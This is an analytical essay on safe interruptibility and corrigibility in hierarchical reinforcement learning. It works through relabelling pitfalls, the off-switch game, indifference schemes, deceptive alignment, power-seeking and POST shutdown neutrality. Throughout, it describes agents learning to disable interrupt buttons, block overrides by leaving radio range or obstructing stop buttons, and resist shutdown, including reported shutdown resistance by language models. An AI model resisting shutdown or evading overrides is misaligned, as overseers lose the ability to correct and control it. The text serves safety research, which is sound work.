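Many methods train goal-driven sub-policies with hindsight relabelling. If a robot was heading for the yard but ended up at the gate, the software stores a second copy of the run with "reach the gate" as its goal. This copy counts as a success, so the robot learns from the failed attempt. Interrupted runs seem well suited to relabelling because a supervisor's stop leaves the robot somewhere other than its goal. The consequences below are inferred from how the method works, not from an experiment.

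If the record contains the executed actions, the relabelled copy is accurate. The robot drove to the gate and braked, and those actions do stop a robot at the gate. An off-policy learner can learn from them even though the supervisor chose the braking.

If the record contains the proposed actions, relabelling can teach the sub-policy the opposite of what the supervisor needs. During a 10-second pause at 50 steps a second, the sub-policy may propose "drive forward" 500 times while the gate holds the robot still. Relabelling these steps for the goal "wait at the gate" counts each one as a success for driving forward. If the robot has also driven forward through the gate 50 times without a stop, then 500 of its 550 records of "drive forward" at that spot, or 91%, are false. If a supervisor later enters "wait at the gate", the robot might drive into the yard.

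Something similar happens if a person carries the robot back to the dock while the recording continues. Relabelling this part of the run as "return to the dock" produces an example of the robot reaching the dock with its motors off. The sub-policy could learn that doing nothing gets the robot to the dock. The software should end the record before anyone moves the robot by hand.

Some hierarchical methods also relabel the high-level policy's choice, replacing the subgoal it chose with the state the sub-policy actually reached. If a supervisor stops the robot at the gate, the relabelled data would show that choosing "gate" leads to a robot at rest there, even though the sub-policy might have driven on without the stop. A relabelled subgoal is safe to train on only if the sub-policy could have reached it without the interruption.

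### When several learners share the interruptions

When both levels of a hierarchy train together, each learns while the other is changing. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) studies a related problem, in which several agents learn at once and people can interrupt any of them.

"Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes control and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he is afraid of a collision. Braking slows both cars and lowers their reward. Bob's car therefore learns to follow so closely that Adam no longer dares to brake, even though his controls still work.

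Dynamic safe interruptibility replaces Orseau and Armstrong's definition for settings where several agents adapt to one another, because no agent there has a single best policy to converge to. It requires that the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often. It also requires that, given the current values, state and action, the probability of any particular update does not depend on how often the agents obey interruptions.

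If every agent sees the actions of all the others and learns values for joint actions, Q-learning satisfies the definition as long as the agents explore enough. If each agent sees only its own actions, it doesn't. In the counterexample, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 if their choices match. The second agent currently prefers 1, and interruptions also force it to choose 1. When the first agent chooses 0, it is rewarded only if the second escapes interruption and happens to explore by choosing 0, which has probability

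(1 − θ) ε / 2

where ε is the exploration rate. With ε = 0.2, the first agent's choice of 0 pays off 10% of the time without interruptions and 1% of the time when θ is 0.9. Since it can't see the interruptions, it learns from them as if they were part of the game.

El Mhamdi and colleagues address this by signaling to every agent when any of them is interrupted and dropping those steps from the training data. They prove that this restores the property for agents that see only their own actions. The proof assumes that an interruption depends on the state and the actions but not on the outcome of the step. Dropping data in other ways can introduce bias. For example, if the software removed every step that led to a particular place, the agents would learn that the place can't be reached.

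A high-level policy that sees options but not motor commands is much like an agent that can't see its partner's actions, but the theorems don't apply directly because they cover agents that all act at once and for a single step. Dropping interrupted options can bias the value estimate even when the stops are completely random. Suppose that half of all fetches take 4 steps and half take 8, so that their average value is about 0.604, and that the supervisor stops the robot with probability 0.1 at every step. About 66% of the short fetches finish but only 43% of the long ones, so the average over finished fetches is 0.630, slightly too high. If she instead stops all the long fetches and none of the short ones, perhaps because the long ones go past people, the estimate rises to 0.729. Cutting the records at the stop is better because it keeps the first part of every run.

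The researchers note that their slow schedules for θ allow for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and that faster schedules may work in practice. They leave neural networks for future work. A network might overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into, so the researchers suggest training more often on data from agents that have gone a long time without interruption.

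### Finishing the task in a simulation

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) propose hiding the interruption from the agent. When someone presses the interrupt button, the software disconnects the agent from the robot and connects it to a simulation of the same scene. The agent continues its task there and collects simulated rewards while a person steers the real robot to safety.

Returning control takes two stages because the real robot may now be far from its work. First, a frozen copy of the policy drives the real robot until it reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has ever received, while the original policy keeps learning in the simulation. The software then copies the original policy's values into the robot, and normal learning resumes.

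The test used a Q-learning agent on a grid, where it earned 10 for each step in one cell and −1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around and sometimes pressed a button, and someone then moved the agent away by remote control. The agent could disable the button by going to it.

| Condition | Reward per run | Did the agent disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
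| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Interruptions with simulation and two-stage return | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions with simulation and immediate return | 9,758 | No |

The third row seems to contradict Orseau and Armstrong's theorem, under which Q-learning should ignore interruptions. This is probably because the remote-controlled moves entered the agent's data as effects of its environment rather than as its own actions, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The two-stage return also proved necessary in a variant with the button elsewhere and no penalty for other cells. An agent that was immediately given back control disabled the button every time, while one with the full method did not.

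In a hierarchy, the simulation could let an interrupted fetch run to its end, and the high-level policy would record the full 0.729. Cutting the record does the same using the agent's own estimate instead of a simulation, and takes much less computation. A simulation could correct a bad estimate, but only if the simulation is accurate. Riedl and Harrison warn that if the task is easier in the simulation, the agent may learn to interrupt itself, and if the task is harder there, the agent may learn to avoid the button. They offer no proof, and their grid was trivial to simulate exactly. They also say that the method guarantees nothing if an agent can inspect and change the code that redirects its inputs.

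### Interruptions and a policy's memory

All of this theory concerns the policy an agent has after training. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* that the theory doesn't cover interruptions of a finished policy. They studied a simulated drone that flies to a destination among other aircraft, with incomplete and sometimes outdated information about the traffic. During an override, a supervisor's steering commands replace those of the drone's policy, a recurrent network, but the network keeps updating its memory from the drone's observations.

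After the override, Conrad and colleagues could recover less information about the task from the network's memory, and the drone was more likely to collide with another aircraft. They suggest that the altered memory leads to different actions, which change the flight path and therefore the observations that enter the memory next. This effect requires no learning, so it could also occur in a policy trained with a safely interruptible algorithm.

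Three new networks take the interruption into account, for instance with a separate memory for it. Compared with the ordinary recurrent network, the best one reduced collisions after interruptions by 74% and mission failures caused by interruptions by 69%, and it did no worse without interruptions. The drone had a single policy and flew at constant speed in a flat simulated space. A sub-policy with a memory would probably face the same problem after a pause, and so would a recurrent high-level policy that kept running while the supervisor chose the goals.

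This remedy works against safe interruptibility. Information about an interruption helps a policy resume well, but it could also help the policy learn where interruptions tend to happen. A designer who adds such an input therefore has more reason to make sure that interruptions don't lower the value of the states and options in which they occur.

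## Could a sub-policy have an incentive to work against an override?

A badly kept record can teach a sub-policy to avoid the places where people stop it. A more worrying possibility is a sub-policy that gains by making an override fail. It has an incentive to do this if some action that makes the override less likely or less effective scores higher, by the sub-policy's own objective, than leaving the override alone. The argument that this could happen has five premises:

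- The sub-policy pursues an objective that the override would frustrate.
- It can detect or predict the override.
- Its actions can affect whether the override happens or works.
- Its horizon, meaning how far ahead rewards still influence its choices, is long enough for this to pay.
- Training has rewarded this behaviour.

How plausible these are depends on the sub-policy. Suppose the warehouse robot has two sub-policies. One closes the gripper on a box, which takes two seconds, and receives only joint angles and wrist-camera images. The other clears the yard overnight, running for six hours, and it plans its own routes, sees the site through several cameras and exchanges messages with staff.

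### A two-second skill and a six-hour job

When stopped, the gripping skill loses at most the pseudo-reward for one grip. If the yard job earns a reward of 1 per box and moves 20 boxes an hour, it loses 60 when stopped halfway through the night. A change of goal might not reduce a sub-policy's reward at all. *Learning Hierarchical Teaching Policies for Cooperative Agents* (2019) uses a design in which the upper level issues a new subgoal every H time steps and the worker earns reward for reaching the current one. If a supervisor's goal arrives when a new subgoal is due, the worker starts earning reward for reaching her goal.

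The gripping skill has no input that shows the supervisor or her stop button, while the yard job's inputs could show her approaching or include a message about her plans. But a sub-policy can learn to avoid overrides without recognising them. For example, the fetching sub-policy that moved to the route behind the shelves had learned only that it received less reward in the yard.

Software can prevent a sub-policy from cancelling an override directly. In the formal hierarchy of *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if several levels call for an interruption at once, the highest level's takes effect. But the yard job could still block an override physically, by driving out of radio range or leaving a pallet in front of the stop button. Conrad and colleagues assume that every override of their drone takes effect once it begins, so their experiment doesn't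 test whether a policy could block one.

The horizon depends on the discount factor as well as on how long the sub-policy runs. At 50 steps a second with γ = 0.99, a reward a minute away has practically no weight, so the yard job would gain almost nothing from a detour that prevents a stop an hour later, even though the job runs all night. If the sub-policy made one decision a minute with the same γ, a reward an hour away would have a weight of 0.55, and the detour might be worth taking.

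Theoretical arguments about shutdown rely on long horizons too. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an argument by Turner and colleagues about an agent that can enter one of two rooms or a state where it stays off forever. Agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time tend to avoid the off state because it rules out all other options. The gripping skill is about to end anyway, so it would gain very little from avoiding a stop.

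Sub-policies that run often have more chances to learn to resist stops. The gripping skill can run 1,800 times an hour, so even a small advantage from avoiding stops can shape its behaviour. Frequent repetition is probably how A2C learned to disable the interruptions in the off-switch grid. The yard job runs once a night, and if the supervisor stops it once a month, it experiences only 12 stops a year. Unless it also trains in simulation, it has little practice at resisting them, even though it has the most to gain.

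### The off-switch game

Even if the high-level policy has good reason to accept human control, the sub-policy may not. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is considering an action worth U to a person. The robot can act immediately, bypassing her off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch it off. The robot's objective is to benefit her, but it is uncertain about U.

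Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A person who knows U allows the action only when it is good, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and the best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max{E[U], 0} = 6 − 2 = 4

where π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U.

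The robot waits because it can learn about U from her decision. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting when e is below 0.4. With these payoffs, the robot should wait if she is less likely to be wrong than the action is to be harmful. A robot that is 99% sure of its action should therefore wait only for someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

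Now suppose the high-level policy waits for approval, but the sub-policy gets a pseudo-reward of 1 for arriving in the yard. If it leaves the stop alone, the supervisor stops it 40% of the time, so its expected pseudo-reward is 0.6. If it can bypass the stop without penalty, its expected pseudo-reward is 1. Her decision still reveals whether the trip is a good idea, but the pseudo-reward doesn't depend on that, so the sub-policy treats her stops as random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when a robot treats a person's decisions as random, waiting is worth pU, where p is the chance that she allows the action. This is never more than the larger of U and 0. The sub-policy therefore won't necessarily defer to the supervisor just because the high-level policy does.

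*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extends this kind of game to explicit shutdown instructions. The person's message includes the instruction and her preferences about the task. The robot can defer to her, block the shutdown or cause it. In a hierarchy, such a message might reach only the high-level policy.

A designer could give the sub-policy a reward c each time it is stopped. Leaving the stop alone is then worth 0.6 + 0.4c. With c = 0.5 this is 0.8, and bypassing the stop still yields more reward. With c = 1.5 it is 1.2, and the sub-policy gains by getting itself stopped. Only c = 1 removes both incentives. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves a similar result for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has an incentive to prevent the button from being pressed if the reward for shutting down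 is too low, and to get it pressed, perhaps by doing harm on purpose, if the reward is too high.

The right compensation also changes during a run. If the software always gives a reward of 1, a sub-policy that has just dropped its box gains from a stop. Soares and colleagues found a related flaw in a scheme meant to keep an agent indifferent to its button. Their example agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can raise its expected utility from 5 to 10 by building a small arm that presses the button on tails. A press gives the agent the utility it would expect without one, and that is now 10 because the button stays unpressed only on heads. Crediting the sub-policy with the value of continuing from its actual state avoids this problem if the estimate is accurate.

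### Does a corrigible agent have corrigible parts?

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators correct it, for example by shutting it down or changing its preferences. They also require it to preserve people's ability to correct it as it creates new subsystems. An agent that stops on command while its subsystems keep working would not be corrigible.

Their indifference scheme doesn't meet this requirement. They imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose software that obeys the shutdown button gives a task value of 99, and software that ignores it gives 100. If someone presses the button, the shutdown part of the agent's utility is 0 with the obedient software and −1,000 with the other. To keep the agent indifferent to the button, the scheme adds 99 to the first and 1,100 to the second. The totals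 after a press are then 99 and 100, the same as without one, so the agent chooses the software that ignores the button, however large the penalty.

A high-level policy doesn't usually write its sub-policies, but it chooses among them. If one fetching sub-policy responds to stops and another delivers 1% more boxes by evading them, a high-level policy with this kind of indifference would choose the second. A person could remove the second sub-policy, but only after discovering what it does.

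*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to extend corrigibility to all the agents that an agent creates, and to any that those create in turn. The method lets the original agent reject updates to all of them, so that it has no reason to avoid creating corrigible ones. It also penalises the agent for creating any that aren't corrigible. The paper proves that this doesn't reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update. The proof assumes we know which actions create agents that aren't corrigible, but it is hard to find out whether a learned sub-policy is corrigible.

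Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* splits the objective into five parts: deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. The weights on the safety parts are large enough that the task can't outweigh them. For example, if the task utility lies between −10 and 10 with a weight of 1, weights of 21 for low impact, 22 for truthfulness and 43 for deference would meet the paper's conditions in the simplest case. Waiting for the person scores +43 on deference and bypassing her scores −43, a difference of 86. Bypassing her could gain at most 44 from truthfulness, 21 from low impact and 20 from the task, a total of 85, which is less than the 86 lost on deference.

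Nayebi also claims to bound the probability that agents that create further agents will violate safety, even when they have learned each part of the objective imperfectly. But in a hierarchical learner, a deference term in the high-level policy's objective doesn't enter the sub-policy's updates. If the sub-policy's only reward is a pseudo-reward for arriving, the designer would have to add a deference term to its objective too.

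### An objective that nobody specified

A sub-policy may learn to resist an override even if training does not directly reward resistance. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and others, introduced the term mesa-optimization. It also describes deceptive alignment, in which the learned optimiser understands the training objective but pursues it only as a means to its own objective.

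In the yard job, this would be a sub-policy that plans to move boxes and obeys "return to the dock" during training because people would change it if it disobeyed. When it didn't expect to be changed, it might ignore the goal. Every training run would look obedient, so resistance could appear later even if training had never rewarded it. But the sub-policy would need a model of its own training and an objective that extends beyond one night. Neither is plausible for the gripping skill, which has narrow inputs and runs for two seconds at a time.

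In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramár argue that an objective can fit training perfectly and still favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation. Their agent can enter an off state, which pays a reward once, or a state that it can keep revisiting. For shutdown to be the best choice, the rewards r must satisfy

r(off) ≥ r(revisited) × V

where V is a discounted count of the visits, which is above 1 when γ is high enough. Suppose V is 10, the off state pays 1 and the other pays 0.05. Shutdown then wins by 1 to 0.5. Swapping the two rewards makes it lose by 0.05 to 10. Because the agent never saw either state in training, both versions fit its training equally well. The reverse doesn't always hold: with rewards of 0.4 for the off state and 0.5 for the other, shutdown loses before and after the swap. More of the possible objectives therefore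 favour staying on.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the assumption that every reward function consistent with training is equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal doesn't need separate training not to steal an unattended albino snake, and he argues that current AI systems also generalise from similar situations. This is a strong objection to treating the count of reward functions as a probability. It is less reassuring for a sub-policy that never encountered a stop or a changed goal in training, and goal misgeneralization shows that a policy can remain competent in new situations while pursuing the wrong goal.

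Some language models have resisted shutdown in tests, though clearer instructions greatly reduced this in most of them. This is indirect evidence about sub-policies, because the models could read about the shutdown and had learned from text what it means, while a motor sub-policy may receive only sensor readings and a goal. The models were also not sub-policies with their own pseudo-reward. No published experiment appears to have first shown that a sub-policy plans for its own objective and then tested whether it resists a human override.

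### How far does rewarding obedience help?

Sceptics can reply that most sub-policies have short horizons, narrow inputs and a reward for obedience, which seems right for the gripping skill. Soares and colleagues consider it straightforward to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button. They think the problem arises only when an agent is capable enough to consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or manipulating its programmers.

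Rewarding obedience could also help with more capable sub-policies. Thorstad compares a preference that depends on a request with one that doesn't. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it once told to. Reward hiding is meant to make a sub-policy's preferences depend on requests in the same way, because the sub-policy earns reward only for its current goal.

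However, a sub-policy that obeys every new goal may gain by preventing the goal from changing. Suppose it earns 1 for completing whichever goal is current, and γ is 0.99 per second. If it is 10 seconds from finishing a fetch but 60 seconds from the dock, the fetch is worth 0.90 and docking 0.55. If its value estimates carry over from one goal to the next, it would gain by blocking the supervisor's command to dock, for instance by staying out of radio range for 10 seconds. Training can remove this incentive by crediting the sub-policy with the old goal's value when the goal changes, as with an interrupted fetch.

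### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a different preference pattern that doesn't require balancing compensation exactly. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is everything the agent does until shutdown. The agent can prefer one four-step trajectory to another, but it has no preference between a two-step trajectory and a four-step one. In practice, it chooses between different lengths at random. Together with some further conditions, this pattern makes the agent neutral, meaning that it never gives up anything it values just to change the probabilities of different trajectory lengths.

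Suppose a sub-policy earns 1 if it completes a four-step run, and the supervisor stops it after two steps 40% of the time. Avoiding the stop would cut its probability to 1% but reduce the reward for finishing to 0.95. An ordinary agent avoids the stop because its expected reward is then 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94, compared with 0.6 otherwise. A neutral agent compares rewards separately for each run length. A two-step run earns nothing either way, and a four-step run earns 0.95 if the agent avoids the stop and 1 if it doesn't, so it does not interfere.

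Neutrality can make an agent reckless. In Thornley's example, an agent can work for $1 or steal $2, and it earns another $100 if it is still running afterwards. It is shut down 99% of the time if it steals and 1% of the time if it works. The neutral agent steals because stealing earns more at each run length, even though the expected earnings are $3 for stealing and $100 for working. Thornley replies that people can at least shut the agent down. A neutral yard job might similarly take a slightly faster route even if the supervisor nearly always stops it there.

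Thorstad's main objection to POST is that it reduces performance. An agent trained this way chooses the shorter run about half the time, even when a longer one would let it achieve far more. This may matter less for a sub-policy, since designers often don't want it to extend its own running time.

*Towards shutdownable agents*, updated in October 2026, tested the training method on deep reinforcement learning agents that collected coins in small grids, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The reward shrank when an agent kept choosing the same run length. On a neutrality scale where 0 means always choosing one length and 1 means choosing two equally often, PPO and A2C agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 in new grids, compared with 0 after ordinary training. They also collected 74% of the coins available for their chosen length, compared with 67% and 64% after ordinary training. The agents learned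 to vary their run length, but the tests didn't measure whether they would give up coins to avoid being stopped, and none of the agents had a hierarchy.

Thornley limits the proposal to shutdown and does not address whether an agent keeps the agents it creates correctable, so each level of a hierarchy would need its own training. The proposal also offers little protection for a goal override. If the supervisor changes the goal input of a shared sub-policy, the run may last as long as before. POST allows the sub-policy to prefer either of two runs of the same length, including the one in which her new goal never reaches it.
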